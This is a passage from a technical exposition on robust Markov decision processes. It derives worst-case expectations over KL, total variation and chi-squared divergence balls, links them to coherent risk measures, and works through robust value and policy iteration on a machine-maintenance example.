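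The table also gives a stopping test. At λ = 10 the tilted row is inside the ball, so its mean of 6.20 is an upper bound on the worst case. The dual function's value of 5.88 is a lower bound. After one evaluation, the planner knows the worst case is between 5.88 and 6.20, and can stop if that range is narrow enough.

If a rough bound is enough, changing the radius doesn't require a new search. With λ fixed at 8.34, the dual function at any radius r is 6.74 − 8.34r. At r = 0.2 this gives 5.07, a valid lower bound slightly below the exact worst case of 5.2. Near ρ = 0.1, each 0.01 increase in the radius lowers the worst case by about 0.08.

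For KL there is a shorter proof that the tilted row is the right one, based on an identity that *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for the Risk-Sensitive Exponential Cost MDP* uses for costs. If p_λ is the tilted row, then for every distribution p with finite divergence from q,

E_p[v] + λ KL(p, q) = λ KL(p, p_λ) − λ log E_q[exp(−v/λ)]

Only the term λ KL(p, p_λ) on the right depends on p. It is never negative and is zero only when p equals p_λ.

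Wang puts the KL dual directly into the Bellman update, replacing the usual r(s, a) + γ E_q[v] with r(s, a) plus γ times the maximum of the dual function over λ. The update depends on the ambiguity set only through ρ and an average under the nominal row. When the nominal model is a simulator, the planner can estimate the average of exp(−v/λ) from nominal samples. It doesn't need samples from the other models in the set, which would be impossible to get.

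### The total variation ball

For total variation, f(t) = ½|t − 1|. When s > ½, st − f(t) grows without limit as t grows, so the conjugate f*(s) is infinite. When s is between −½ and ½, st − f(t) is largest at t = 1, so f*(s) = s. When s < −½, it is largest at t = 0, so f*(s) = −½.

The infinite case imposes a condition, since the dual function is useful only if η − λ/2 is no higher than the lowest next-state value. Setting α = η + λ/2 turns the remaining terms into

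E_q[ min(v, α) ] − λρ, with λ at least α − min v

The smallest allowed λ is best, so λ drops out and the worst case is

max over α of E_q[ min(v, α) ] − ρ ( α − min v )

where α runs from the lowest value to the highest. The number α is a clipping level: the planner cuts every value above it down to α. The worst case is the mean of the clipped values minus ρ times their range.

As α increases, the clipped mean rises at a rate equal to the nominal probability of values above α, and the penalty rises at rate ρ. The best α is therefore the lowest next-state value for which the nominal probability of higher values is at most ρ. The planner can find it by sorting the values and scanning them once.

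With ρ = 0.2 in the example, the state worth 10 has probability 0.6, so α must be 10, which clips nothing. The worst case is 7.5 − 0.2 × 10 = 5.5, as for the restricted ball earlier. The row becomes (0.3, 0.3, 0.4).

With ρ = 0.7, α falls to 5. The clipped values are (0, 5, 5), with mean 4.5 and range 5, so the worst case is 4.5 − 3.5 = 1.0. Nature can now move more probability than the best state has, so it takes all 0.6 from the state with value 10 and another 0.1 from the state with value 5, which leaves (0.8, 0.2, 0). States with values above α lose all their probability, so how far above α they are doesn't affect the worst case.

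A next state with nominal probability zero has no ratio p/q, so its term in the Lagrangian has to use p(s′) itself. Under total variation, putting probability p(s′) on such a state adds ½ p(s′) to the divergence, and the term is p(s′) (v(s′) − η + λ/2). Nature could make this term arbitrarily negative unless η − λ/2 is at most v(s′). The seen states already impose the same condition, so the only change is that min v now covers unseen states too. In the disaster example, where this minimum is −100, the formula gives −14.5, as before.

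Kuhn and colleagues prove one duality theorem for the restricted ball and another for the unrestricted ball. The two duals differ only in this condition, which has no effect for the KL or chi-squared divergence.

Iyengar's technical report contains some errors that matter to anyone implementing its formulas. Its KL formula is right, although signs in the exponents change during the proof. In the lemma for absolute differences, the printed formula uses the mean of the original values where the derivation has the mean of the clipped values, so as printed it returns the nominal mean at every radius. The rule for the best clipping level compares the probability above α with the full L1 radius, but it should use half that radius, which is the total variation radius.

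### How many numbers remain

For KL, η has a closed form, so the planner searches only over λ, while for total variation λ has a closed form, which leaves a search over α. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) eliminates λ for a family of divergences based on powers of p/q, which includes chi-squared. If f allows neither λ nor η to be eliminated, the planner searches over both. This search is still easy because the dual function is concave. For any fixed ratios L, the Lagrangian is linear in λ and η, and the dual function is the minimum of these linear functions. Every local maximum is therefore global, so an ascent method can find the best value.

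### The worst case as a measure of risk

The dual formulas contain only the nominal row q and the next-state values, so someone who is certain that q is right could also compute them. For that person, the formulas measure how much to lower the value of an uncertain outcome to account for risk.

The worst case over a fixed ball is a function of the value vector v. If every value falls, the worst case can't rise. Adding a constant to every value adds the same constant to the worst case, and multiplying every value by a positive constant multiplies the worst case by that constant. The worst case of the average of two value vectors is at least the average of their worst cases. A function with these properties is a coherent risk measure (for losses, the last inequality is reversed). Grand-Clément gives the converse for finitely many outcomes: every coherent risk measure is the lowest mean over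 some closed, convex set of distributions, called its risk envelope. Every ball in the sections above is the risk envelope of some coherent risk measure.

Conditional value at risk, the mean of the worst fraction β of outcomes, shows the connection from the other side. Its risk envelope contains every distribution that raises no nominal probability by more than a factor of 1/β. This is an f-divergence ball with an unusual f, equal to zero for ratios up to 1/β and infinite above that. Its conjugate is max(s, 0)/β, the best λ is zero, and the general dual becomes

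max over η of η − E_q[ max(η − v, 0) ] / β

For β = 0.2 in the example, the worst fifth of outcomes consists of probability 0.1 at value 0 and probability 0.1 at value 5, so its mean is 2.5. The formula also gives 2.5 at η = 5.

For KL, the term −λ log E_q[exp(−v/λ)] is the entropic risk measure, which is the exponential criterion of risk-sensitive control. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria* (2022) describes the duality between this criterion and objectives with a KL term, and cites earlier work in control theory proving that a robust control problem is equivalent to one with an exponential cost. When λ is large, the criterion is roughly the mean minus the variance divided by 2λ. At λ = 8.34 it values the example row at 6.74 instead of 7.5, and the KL ball's radius term, λρ, subtracts another 0.83. Choosing the best λ for a given radius gives what Grand-Clément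 calls the entropic value at risk, at level exp(−ρ), or 0.905 here. That measure is coherent, but the exponential criterion with λ fixed as a penalty isn't, because doubling the values less than doubles the result.

The link extends beyond a single row. *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for the Risk-Sensitive Exponential Cost MDP* (2022) considers the long-run exponential cost of a Markov chain, which equals the largest value, over all alternative transition matrices, of the average cost minus a multiple of the average KL divergence between the rows of the two matrices. *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs* (2023) connects planning with a divergence penalty to planning with a wider class of risk measures that includes the entropic one. Bäuerle and Glauner (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes and their Connection to Risk Measures*, study finite-horizon problems with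 costs and identify cases in which solving the robust problem is the same as minimising a coherent risk measure.

The owner of a single machine who trusts the estimated failure probability of 0.1 could therefore still use a robust plan out of caution about breakdowns. The radius would then reflect the owner's attitude to risk and wouldn't shrink as data accumulated, whereas a radius meant to cover estimation error should. The Bellman update also applies the risk measure to the next-state value in every period, rather than once to the discounted total. Two plans whose totals have the same distribution can therefore receive different robust values if one resolves its uncertainty in a single period and the other spreads it over many.

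## The chi-squared ball step by step

For the chi-squared ball, as for total variation, the planner searches over a clipping level α. Two common formulas for this search have the same maximum but differ at most values of α, and a planner who mixes up their details can get a wrong answer.

### Eliminating λ

The derivation starts from the conjugate of f(t) = (t − 1)², the largest value of st − (t − 1)² over t ≥ 0. The slope in t is s − 2(t − 1), which is zero at t = 1 + s/2. If s is below −2, that point is negative and the best allowed choice is t = 0. Writing (x)₊ for the larger of x and 0, both cases fit into one expression:

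f*(s) = (1 + s/2)₊² − 1

Substituting s = (η − v)/λ into the general dual gives

η + λ − λρ − E_q[ (η + 2λ − v)₊² ] / (4λ)

The combination η + 2λ is the clipping level α. In terms of α and λ the dual function becomes

α − λ(1 + ρ) − E_q[ (α − v)₊² ] / (4λ)

For a fixed α, the two subtracted terms have a product that doesn't depend on λ. Two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal, and that sum is twice the square root of the product. The best λ is therefore ½ √( E_q[(α − v)₊²] / (1 + ρ) ), and

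worst case = max over α of α − √( (1 + ρ) E_q[ (α − v)₊² ] )

We call this the shortfall form because (α − v)₊ is the amount by which a next state's value falls short of α. *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Robust Markov Decision Processes* uses this form to analyze chi-squared sets.

The conjugate also gives the worst distribution. The best ratio p/q in each state is t = 1 + s/2, cut off at zero, which equals (α − v)₊/(2λ). Since the probabilities add up to one,

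p(s′) = q(s′) (α − v(s′))₊ / E_q[ (α − v)₊ ]

Adam and Mácha (2019), in *Projections onto the canonical simplex with additional linear inequalities*, derive the same distribution directly from the optimality conditions of nature's problem. They call this divergence the "modified" chi-squared distance and use "chi-squared distance" for the version that divides by p, so their formulas for the modified distance are the ones that apply here.

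Unlike the KL ratio, the chi-squared ratio p/q decreases linearly with the next state's value until it reaches zero at α, so p assigns zero probability to any next state with value α or more.

### Clipping the values

The other formula comes from a bound on how far nature can lower a mean. Take any vector of next-state values w, with nominal mean m and nominal standard deviation s, and any p in the ball. Because p and q both add up to one,

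E_p[w] − m = Σ (p − q)(w − m)

Multiplying and dividing each term by √q and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that this sum is at least −√( Σ (p − q)²/q ) × s. The square root is at most √ρ, so

E_p[w] ≥ m − √ρ s

With w = v, the bound is the nominal mean minus √ρ times the nominal standard deviation. It holds at every radius, but nature can't always reach it. To reach it, nature needs the distribution

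p(s′) = q(s′) [ 1 − √ρ (v(s′) − m)/s ]

and if ρ is large, this formula gives negative probabilities to the most valuable next states.

Clipping repairs the bound. Replacing every value above α by α can only lower the values, so any lower bound for the clipped values also holds for the original ones. The planner can then choose the α that gives the highest bound:

worst case = max over α of E_q[ min(v, α) ] − √( ρ Var_q[ min(v, α) ] )

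This is the clipped form, and Iyengar proves that its maximum over α equals the worst-case expected value. In the proof, each constraint p(s′) ≥ 0 gets its own multiplier. The best multiplier is (v(s′) − α)₊, the amount, if any, by which v(s′) exceeds a level α that is the same for every next state. Subtracting these multipliers from v leaves min(v, α), so the only remaining unknown is α, instead of one multiplier per next state. Shi and colleagues use the clipped form in their version of value iteration, with α limited to the range between the lowest and highest next-state values.

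### Why the two maxima agree

Fix α and let m and s be the nominal mean and standard deviation of the clipped values min(v, α). The shortfall (α − v)₊ is α minus the clipped value, so its mean square is (α − m)² + s². Another use of Cauchy–Schwarz gives

√(1 + ρ) × √( (α − m)² + s² ) ≥ (α − m) + √ρ s

Subtracting both sides from α shows that the shortfall form at α is at most m − √ρ s, which is the clipped form at the same α. The clipped form at any α is at most the worst case, by the bound in the previous subsection. The maximum of the shortfall form over α equals the worst case, by strong duality. The clipped form lies between the shortfall form and the worst case at every α, so its maximum also equals the worst case.

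Equality in the inequality requires

α = m + s/√ρ

This equation determines the α that maximises the shortfall form. That α also maximises the clipped form, although the clipped form can have other maximisers.

### Two radii for one row

The earlier row q = (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) with v = (0, 5, 10) has a nominal mean of 7.5 and a variance of 11.25. The table gives both forms at several clipping levels, for a small radius and a large one.

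| α | Shortfall form, ρ = 0.2 | Clipped form, ρ = 0.2 | Shortfall form, ρ = 3 | Clipped form, ρ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.27 | 3.83 | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| 6.545 | 4.10 | 4.56 | 2.07 | 2.07 |
| 10 | 5.42 | 6.00 | 1.63 | 1.69 |
| 15 | 6.00 | 6.00 | −1.43 | 1.69 |
| 20 | 5.82 | 6.00 | −5.88 | 1.69 |

At ρ = 0.2 the clipped form rises until α reaches 10, the highest value in the row, and stays at 6.0 from there on, because a higher α clips nothing. The worst case is

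7.5 − √(0.2 × 11.25) = 7.5 − 1.5 = 6

The shortfall form has a single peak at α = 7.5 + 3.354/√0.2 = 15. The shortfalls there are 15, 10 and 5, so the mean squared shortfall is 0.1 × 225 + 0.3 × 100 + 0.6 × 25 = 67.5. The value at the peak is 15 − √(1.2 × 67.5) = 15 − 9 = 6. Weighting the shortfalls by q and rescaling to sum to 1 gives the worst distribution, (0.2, 0.4, 0.4).

An implementation that limits α to the range of v is correct for the clipped form but not for the shortfall form, where it would return 5.42 instead of 6 in this example. For values between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), *Towards Theoretical Understandings* gives a safe range for α in the shortfall form, from 0 to C/((C − 1)(1 − γ)) with C = √(1 + ρ). The upper end is about 115 for γ = 0.9 and ρ = 0.2. The equation α = m + s/√ρ gives a tighter upper bound. Values between 0 and M with mean m have a standard deviation of at most √(m(M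 − m)), so the best α is at most ½M(1 + √(1 + 1/ρ)), or 17.2 here.

At ρ = 3 the peak is at α ≈ 6.545, between the values 5 and 10, so clipping lowers the 10 to 6.545. The clipped values (0, 5, 6.545) have mean 5.427 and variance 3.75, and the worst case is 5.427 − √(3 × 3.75) ≈ 2.07. The shortfalls below α are 6.545, 1.545 and 0, which gives a worst distribution of about (0.585, 0.415, 0), with no probability on the best state.

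The unclipped formula gives 7.5 − √(3 × 11.25) ≈ 1.69. The weights that give this value are (0.487, 0.687, −0.175). They add up to one and satisfy the radius constraint, but they aren't a probability distribution because the third is negative.

### When clipping has no effect

The unclipped formula is exact as long as its distribution has no negative entries. The entry for the most valuable next state is the first to reach zero, when √ρ (max v − m)/s = 1. The condition is therefore

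ρ ≤ variance / (max v − mean)²

In the example this is 11.25/2.5² = 1.8. At ρ = 1.8 the worst distribution is (0.4, 0.6, 0) and the worst-case value is 3.

Beyond the threshold, the row behaves like a smaller row containing only the surviving states. Let Q be the total nominal probability of the survivors, and rescale their nominal probabilities to add up to one. The divergence Σ (p − q)²/q equals Σ p²/q − 1, and rescaling q by 1/Q multiplies Σ p²/q by Q. A distribution on the survivors that is within ρ of the original row is therefore within

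(1 + ρ)Q − 1

of the rescaled row. For ρ = 3, the survivors are the states worth 0 and 5, with Q = 0.4 and rescaled probabilities (0.25, 0.75). Their mean is 3.75, their variance is 4.6875, and the reduced radius is 0.6. The worst case is 3.75 − √(0.6 × 4.6875) ≈ 2.07, as before.

When the radius reaches the certainty threshold, 1/x − 1, the worst-case distribution puts all its probability on the lowest-valued state, whose nominal probability is x. Adam and Mácha show that if several states tie for the lowest value, the worst-case distribution keeps their nominal proportions, so x is their combined nominal probability.

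### A penalty on the standard deviation

While clipping has no effect, the robust Bellman update for one action is

r(s, a) + γ [ nominal mean of v − √ρ × nominal standard deviation of v ]

A planner can compute the worst case from two averages, without a search. The penalty grows with the square root of the radius, so it rises steeply at first. In the example, it is 0.75 at ρ = 0.05 and 1.5 at ρ = 0.2. At ρ = 0.2 the best λ is 3.75, so increasing the radius by 0.01 lowers the worst case by a little under 0.04.

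If the planner fixes λ instead of ρ, nature may pick any distribution, but λ times its divergence from the nominal one is added to the expected value that nature minimizes. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) study this kind of problem in *Robust Markov Decision Processes without Model Estimation*. With f(t) = (t − 1)² and no clipping, the minimum is the nominal mean minus the variance divided by 4λ. At λ = 3.75 that is 7.5 − 0.75 = 6.75, and subtracting λρ = 0.75 gives the worst case of 6 for the ball.

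For a row with only two next states, the standard deviation formula is exact until the radius is large enough for nature to choose the worse state with certainty. The running machine fails with nominal probability 0.1, so the standard deviation of the failure indicator (1 if it fails, 0 if not) is √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3. The machine's worst-case failure probability is therefore 0.1 + 0.3√ρ. This equals 2/9 at a radius of about 0.17, where the planner switches to maintenance.

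The standard deviation counts deviations above and below the mean equally, but the worst case depends on their direction. In a "disaster" row, the next state has value −100 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise. In a "windfall" row, it has value +100 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise. Both rows have a standard deviation of about 9.95, so at ρ = 0.2 the formula subtracts 4.45 from each mean.

For the disaster row, the formula correctly gives −1 − 4.45 = −5.45, and nature raises the probability of the disaster from 0.01 to about 0.054. For the windfall row, it gives 1 − 4.45 = −3.45, which is impossible because no next state is worth less than 0. The true worst case is 0, which nature reaches by removing the windfall. Clipping takes effect above a radius of about 0.01 in the windfall row, but only above 99 in the disaster row. A planner can therefore read the result as a standard deviation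 penalty only after checking the condition on ρ, which matters most in rows with a rare, very valuable next state.

### What happens without p ≥ 0

Negative probabilities were a practical obstacle before Iyengar's lemma. Iyengar reports that the 2002 version of Nilim and El Ghaoui's work also considered chi-squared sets, but that its algorithm could handle them only after dropping the constraint p ≥ 0, which enlarges the set. The enlarged set contains vectors such as (0.487, 0.687, −0.175), and the unclipped formula gives the worst case over it.

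For a single row, the unclipped formula still gives a valid lower bound, but it can be much too low. At ρ = 9 in the example, it gives −2.56, while the lowest next-state value is 0.

The error can also change which action looks best. Suppose that at ρ = 3 the planner compares the example row with another action that has the same reward and a guaranteed next value of 1.9. The row is better because its worst-case value is 2.07, but the unclipped formula gives 1.69, so a planner using it would pick the other action.

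Raising a state's value can lower the unclipped result. If the best state's value rises from 10 to 20, the unclipped result at ρ = 3 falls from 1.69 to −0.49. The true worst-case value stays at 2.07, because the worst-case distribution puts no probability on that state in either case.

Negative weights can also cause value iteration to increase errors in the values. The absolute values of the weights (0.487, 0.687, −0.175) add up to 1.35, so an error of 1 in each value can become an error of 1.35 in the average. Multiplying by γ = 0.9 reduces it to 1.21, which is still larger than the error before the sweep.

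Ho and colleagues discuss a 2021 method by Derman and others that takes the same shortcut. It plans robustly in almost the same time as ordinary planning, but its worst-case "probabilities" may be negative or fail to add up to one. They warn that its policies can be conservative for this reason, and that it works only for small ambiguity sets, whose size must shrink in proportion to 1/√S, where S is the number of states.

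For chi-squared sets, the shortcut introduces no error when ρ is below the threshold in every row. The planner can check each row with very little computation, and needs the full calculation only for rows that fail the check.

### An exact answer by sorting

The best α satisfies an equation that Adam and Mácha state for this divergence:

E_q[ (α − v)₊² ] = (1 + ρ) ( E_q[ (α − v)₊ ] )²

While α lies between two neighbouring next-state values, the set of states with a positive shortfall doesn't change, so both sides of the equation are quadratic in α. The planner can solve one quadratic for each interval and keep the solution that lies in the interval it was computed for.

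Suppose the first k states in increasing order of value have a positive shortfall. Let Q be the sum of their nominal probabilities, A the sum of q v and C the sum of q v². The equation becomes

Qα² − 2Aα + C = (1 + ρ)(Qα − A)²

Its larger root is the mean of the first k states, plus their standard deviation divided by the square root of the reduced radius (1 + ρ)Q − 1. The mean and standard deviation here use the rescaled probabilities. The smaller root lies below the mean and would make the average shortfall negative, so it is never the answer. The full procedure is:

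1. Remove next states with nominal probability zero and sort the rest by value.
2. If ρ is at least 1/x − 1, where x is the combined probability of the lowest-valued states, return the lowest value and stop.
3. Go through the sorted states once, keeping running totals of q, q v and q v².
4. After each state, compute the reduced radius (1 + ρ)Q − 1. If it is zero or negative, go on to the next state.
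5. Otherwise compute the larger root. If it is above the current state's value and no higher than the next one's, stop. After the last state there is no upper limit.
6. Return the mean of the states included so far minus the square root of the reduced radius times their standard deviation.

For ρ = 3 in the example, the reduced radius is −0.6 after one state, so the procedure adds the second state. The reduced radius is then 0.6, and the quadratic is 0.24α² − 1.8α + 1.5 = 0, with roots 0.955 and 6.545. The larger root lies between 5 and 10, and the procedure returns 2.07. For ρ = 0.2, the reduced radius is negative until all three states are included, and the root is 15.

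For a row with S next states, sorting takes O(S log S) time and the remaining steps take O(S). The result is exact apart from rounding, whereas the KL ball needs an iterative search. When the reward doesn't depend on the next state, every row in a sweep of value iteration uses the same vector v, so the planner can sort once per sweep and make a single pass through each row. Subtracting the lowest value from v before step 3 and adding it back at the end avoids rounding errors when the values are large and close together.

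Iyengar gives the same kind of algorithm for the clipped form, but the technical report's formulas need two corrections. Let a be the sum of q v over the unclipped states, c the sum of q v² over them, and b the nominal probability of the clipped ones. The variance of the clipped values is c + bα² − (a + bα)², and the report prints a plus sign in place of the minus, though the objective function a few lines later has the right sign. The condition for the best α should read

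c + bα² − (a + bα)² = ρ ( (1 − b)α − a )²

The printed equation multiplies the left side by b² but leaves out a factor of b next to a on the right. In the example at ρ = 3, its roots for the interval from 5 to 10 are about 4.24 and 13.26. Both lie outside the interval, so a program that uses it misses the correct α of 6.545.

Sorting works because nature empties the next states in order of value. This order holds because the chi-squared divergence weights each squared difference (p − q)² by 1/q, which makes the weight times the nominal probability the same in every state. Ho and colleagues also treat sets with general weights. There, a state with a small nominal probability and a small weight can run out of probability before a more valuable one does, so sorting by value alone no longer identifies the states that keep some probability. Their method for the general case takes time of order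 S² per row.

Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2022), in *Robust φ-Divergence MDPs*, solve the same row problem in reverse by finding the smallest divergence at which the mean falls to a given target. They need this version for sets in which all the actions in a state share one radius. When clipping has no effect, the smallest divergence is the squared drop in the mean divided by the variance, so lowering the example's mean from 7.5 to 6 takes a divergence of 2.25/11.25 = 0.2. Their exact method also sorts the values and solves small quadratic problems, again in time of order S log S. On random rows with 1,000 next states, it took 0.05 milliseconds on average, compared with about 50 for MOSEK, a commercial solver. With 3,000 next states, the times were 0.17 and 153 milliseconds.

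### A bisection version

Bisection is easier to program and gives as much accuracy as the planner wants. For any α above the lowest value, let p_α be the distribution with probabilities proportional to q (α − v)₊. Its chi-squared divergence from q is

E_q[ (α − v)₊² ] / ( E_q[ (α − v)₊ ] )² − 1

and this falls as α rises, because adding the same amount to every shortfall makes the shortfalls more alike. If the divergence is above ρ, then α is too low. If it is below ρ, then α is too high.

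The planner first checks whether ρ is at most the variance divided by (max v − mean)². If it is, the unclipped formula gives the answer without a search. Otherwise, the best α lies between the lowest and highest values in the row. If ρ is at or above the certainty threshold of 1/x − 1, the answer is the lowest value. The table shows the first four steps for ρ = 3, starting from the interval 0 to 10.

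| α | Divergence of p_α | Clipped form at α | Mean under p_α | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.00 | 1.902 | 0 | raise α |
| 7.5 | 2.33 | 2.031 | 2.50 | lower α |
| 6.25 | 3.38 | 2.068 | 1.88 | raise α |
| 6.875 | 2.70 | 2.067 | 2.25 | lower α |

As in the KL search, the search also bounds the worst case. The clipped form gives a lower bound, and the mean under any p_α inside the ball gives an upper bound. After four steps, the worst case is known to be between 2.068 and 2.25. The lower bound is already within 0.005 of the exact answer because the clipped form is nearly flat around its peak. Fourteen halvings narrow the interval for α to 0.0006.

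If the search over α stops early, the planner should report the value of the clipped form at the best α found so far, because the clipped form is never lower than the shortfall form at the same α.

The clipped form isn't always concave. Its slope is the nominal probability of the states above α times a factor that has the same sign as the slope of the shortfall form. When α passes a next-state value, that probability drops suddenly, so a falling curve becomes less steep. The clipped form still rises up to the best α and never rises after it, so bisection on the divergence and other searches for a single peak find the maximum. Methods that rely on concavity, such as building a bound from tangent lines, should use the shortfall form, which is concave for every row and radius.

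## Solving the whole planning problem

The methods so far handle one row at a time, finding the lowest mean in the ball for given next-state values. But those values depend on later decisions, so the planner has to find the values and the policy together. Robust value iteration does this by repeatedly solving every row and updating the values until they converge.

### Robust value iteration

For each state s and action a, let w(s, a) be the worst-case next value, the lowest mean of v over the ball around that row. The robust values satisfy the robust Bellman equation:

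v(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ w(s, a) ]

The right-hand side turns one vector of values v into another, written Tv, and T is the robust Bellman operator. With a chi-squared ball around each row, the procedure is:

1. Start with any guess for v.
2. Sort the states by their current values.
3. For each state and action, compute w(s, a) with one pass through the sorted row.
4. For each state, add the reward to γ w(s, a), keep the largest result as the new value and record the action that gave it.
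5. Go back to step 2 unless the largest change in any value is below a chosen threshold.

If the reward depends on the next state, the planner applies step 3 to r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) instead of v and sorts each row separately.

An optimal policy needs only one action per state when every row has its own ball, because the worst case for one action then doesn't affect the worst case for another. A random mix of actions therefore has a value equal to a weighted average of their worst-case values, which is never above the largest one.

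With S states and A actions, a sweep of ordinary value iteration takes time of order S²A, because it passes once through each of the SA rows. The chi-squared version sorts once and then makes the same passes, so its running time is of the same order.

### Why the sweeps converge

Take two value vectors u and v that differ by at most d in any state. Under any distribution p, the mean of u is at most the mean of v plus d. This includes the distribution that is worst for v, so the worst-case mean of u is at most the worst-case mean of v plus d. Multiplying by γ and adding the reward shows that every action is worth at most γd more under u than under v, and the same is true of the best action. Exchanging u and v gives the bound in the other direction, so

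largest difference between Tu and Tv ≤ γ × largest difference between u and v

This makes T a γ-contraction, so it has exactly one fixed point, v*, and every sweep reduces the largest error to at most γ times its previous size. Grand-Clément points out that the proof doesn't need rectangularity. Without rectangularity, however, v* may not be the robust value of any policy.

T is also monotone: raising some of the values in v can't lower any value in Tv, since no mean falls when values rise.

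### When to stop

The planner can't see the distance from v to v*, but can see how much the last sweep changed. Call the largest change δ. The distance from v to v* is at most δ plus the distance from Tv to v*, and the second distance is at most γ times the first. Rearranging gives

distance from v to v* ≤ δ / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9, a sweep that changes no value by more than 0.001 started from values within 0.01 of the answer. Grand-Clément also bounds the number of sweeps in advance. If the first sweep changes the values by at most D, the planner reaches accuracy ε after at most

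log( D / (ε(1 − γ)) ) / (1 − γ)

sweeps, rounded down, plus one. For the machine with a starting guess of zero, D is 20, so reaching 0.01 takes at most 100 sweeps.

A policy can be less accurate than the values used to choose it. If v is within ε of v*, the policy that looks best under v can lose up to 2γε/(1 − γ) in robust value by Grand-Clément's bound, which is 0.18 for ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9. Using δ directly gives a better bound. By the same argument, the recorded policy's robust value and v* are both within γδ/(1 − γ) of Tv, so the loss is at most 2γδ/(1 − γ), or 0.018 for δ = 0.001 and the same γ.

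If no value fell in the last sweep, the new values are a lower bound on the robust value of the policy recorded in that sweep, and no error bound is needed. By monotonicity, repeatedly applying that policy's own update can only raise the values further, and they converge to the policy's robust value. Starting from the lowest reward divided by 1 − γ, which is −200 for the machine, ensures that no value falls in any sweep, so the planner can stop at any time and still have a valid lower bound.

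### When the inner search is inexact

For KL balls, the planner finds each w(s, a) by bisection, which leaves a small error. Ho and colleagues note that approximation is unavoidable for most sets with curved boundaries because the exact answer may be irrational.

Suppose that every computed w(s, a) is within e of the true worst case. Each sweep then adds an error of at most γe, while the contraction multiplies the old error by at most γ. Over many sweeps the total approaches

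γe + γ²e + γ³e + … = γe / (1 − γ)

This is 9e at γ = 0.9 and 99e at γ = 0.99, so the effective horizon multiplies the inner error. An inner tolerance of 0.01 per row allows an error of almost 1 in the final values when γ = 0.99.

If the planner uses the lower bound from the dual for every w(s, a), the computed values stay below v* as long as the starting guess is below v*, and the floor check still works.

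Inner errors can also prevent the stopping rule from ever being met. Two successive sweeps can differ by as much as 2γe/(1 − γ) even after many sweeps. Guaranteeing that the difference falls to a threshold of 0.001 at γ = 0.9 therefore requires an inner tolerance below about 0.00006. Bisection can reach this with little extra computation, since ten more halvings make the search interval about a thousand times narrower.

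### The machine with a chi-squared ball

As before, a chi-squared ball changes only the machine's row for running, whose worst-case failure probability is p = 0.1 + 0.3√ρ. This assumes that a failed machine is worth less than a working one, which always holds here because v(failed) = −20 + 0.9 v(working) and no value can be below −200. The robust Bellman equation for the working state is

v(working) = max of 10 + 0.9 [ (1 − p) v(working) + p v(failed) ] and 5 + 0.9 v(working)

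Always running is worth (10 − 18p)/(0.1 + 0.09p), and always maintaining is worth 50.

| Radius ρ | Worst failure probability | Robust value of running | Best action | Robust value of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 75.2 | Run | 75.2 |
| 0.05 | 0.167 | 60.8 | Run | 60.8 |
| 0.10 | 0.195 | 55.2 | Run | 55.2 |
| 0.15 | 0.216 | 51.1 | Run | 51.1 |
| 0.20 | 0.234 | 47.8 | Maintain | 50 |
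| 0.50 | 0.312 | 34.2 | Maintain | 50 |

The best action changes at the threshold found earlier, a failure probability of about 0.222 or a radius of about 0.166. Below that radius, the robust policy is the same as the ordinary one, and the radius affects only the reported floor. Above it, neither the policy nor its value depends on the radius. A planner who knows the right radius is between 0.02 and 0.12 can therefore choose an action without narrowing it down, though the floor would fall from about 65.9 to 53.5 across that range.

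Value iteration can select a suboptimal policy before it converges. At ρ = 0.1, starting from zero, the first sweep gives values of 10 for the working state and −20 for the failed one. This gap of 30 overstates the loss from failure, so the second sweep prefers maintenance to running, 14 to 13.7. The gap then narrows to 25, and the third sweep prefers running, 18.2 to 17.6, as does every later sweep. The values are within 0.01 of the optimum after 81 sweeps. Starting from −200, which gives a lower bound on the optimal values at every sweep, takes 97.

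### Robust policy iteration

Policy iteration takes fewer steps, but each step requires more computation. The planner picks a policy, computes its robust value, switches to the actions that are best under that value, and repeats until no switch improves the policy.

Suppose the radius is 0.2 and the planner starts with the ordinary plan, which is to run the machine. The robust value of running is 47.8. Maintaining for one period and then running gives 5 + 0.9 × 47.8 = 48.0, which is higher, so the planner switches to maintenance. Always maintaining is worth 50. Running for one period and then maintaining gives only 49.7, so the procedure stops after evaluating two policies, instead of making dozens of sweeps.

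If the new actions raise the right-hand side of the Bellman equation in some states and lower it in none, the new policy's robust value is at least as high in every state, by monotonicity. The planner therefore never returns to a policy with a lower value, and with one ball per row there are only finitely many policies that fix an action in each state. Grand-Clément proves that each round multiplies the error by at most γ, as in value iteration. He also proves that the planner can improve any policy that isn't optimal from every starting state by changing its choice in a single state.

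The expensive step is computing the robust value of a policy. With the policy fixed, nature faces a Markov decision process of its own, in which the "actions" in each state are the distributions in the balls and the aim is to minimise the planner's reward. The planner can solve this problem by policy iteration as well:

1. Find the worst distribution in each row for the current values.
2. Solve the linear equations for the policy's value under those distributions.
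3. Repeat until the distributions stop changing, or the values change by less than a tolerance.

In the machine example, one round is enough, because the worst failure probability is the same whatever the values are. In larger problems, each round requires solving a system of S equations. For this reason, Grand-Clément expects robust policy iteration to need much more computation than value iteration, at least without problem-specific shortcuts.

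The variants evaluate each policy approximately instead of exactly. In modified policy iteration, the planner updates the values a few times with the policy fixed before looking for better actions. Each of these updates computes the worst case for only one action per state, so it takes about 1/A as much computation as a full sweep. Ho and colleagues credit the robust version to Kaufman and Schaefer (2013), for sets with a separate ball per row. Their own partial policy iteration, from 2021, extends the idea to sets in which the actions in a state share a budget.

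### What is known about running time

Value iteration is efficient for a fixed discount factor γ. The number of sweeps grows with the logarithm of the accuracy, and each sweep takes time of order S²A for chi-squared balls. But the number of sweeps also grows roughly in proportion to the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ). Moving from γ = 0.99 to γ = 0.9999 adds two digits to the input and multiplies the number of sweeps by more than 100. Value iteration is therefore not a polynomial-time algorithm when γ is part of the input.

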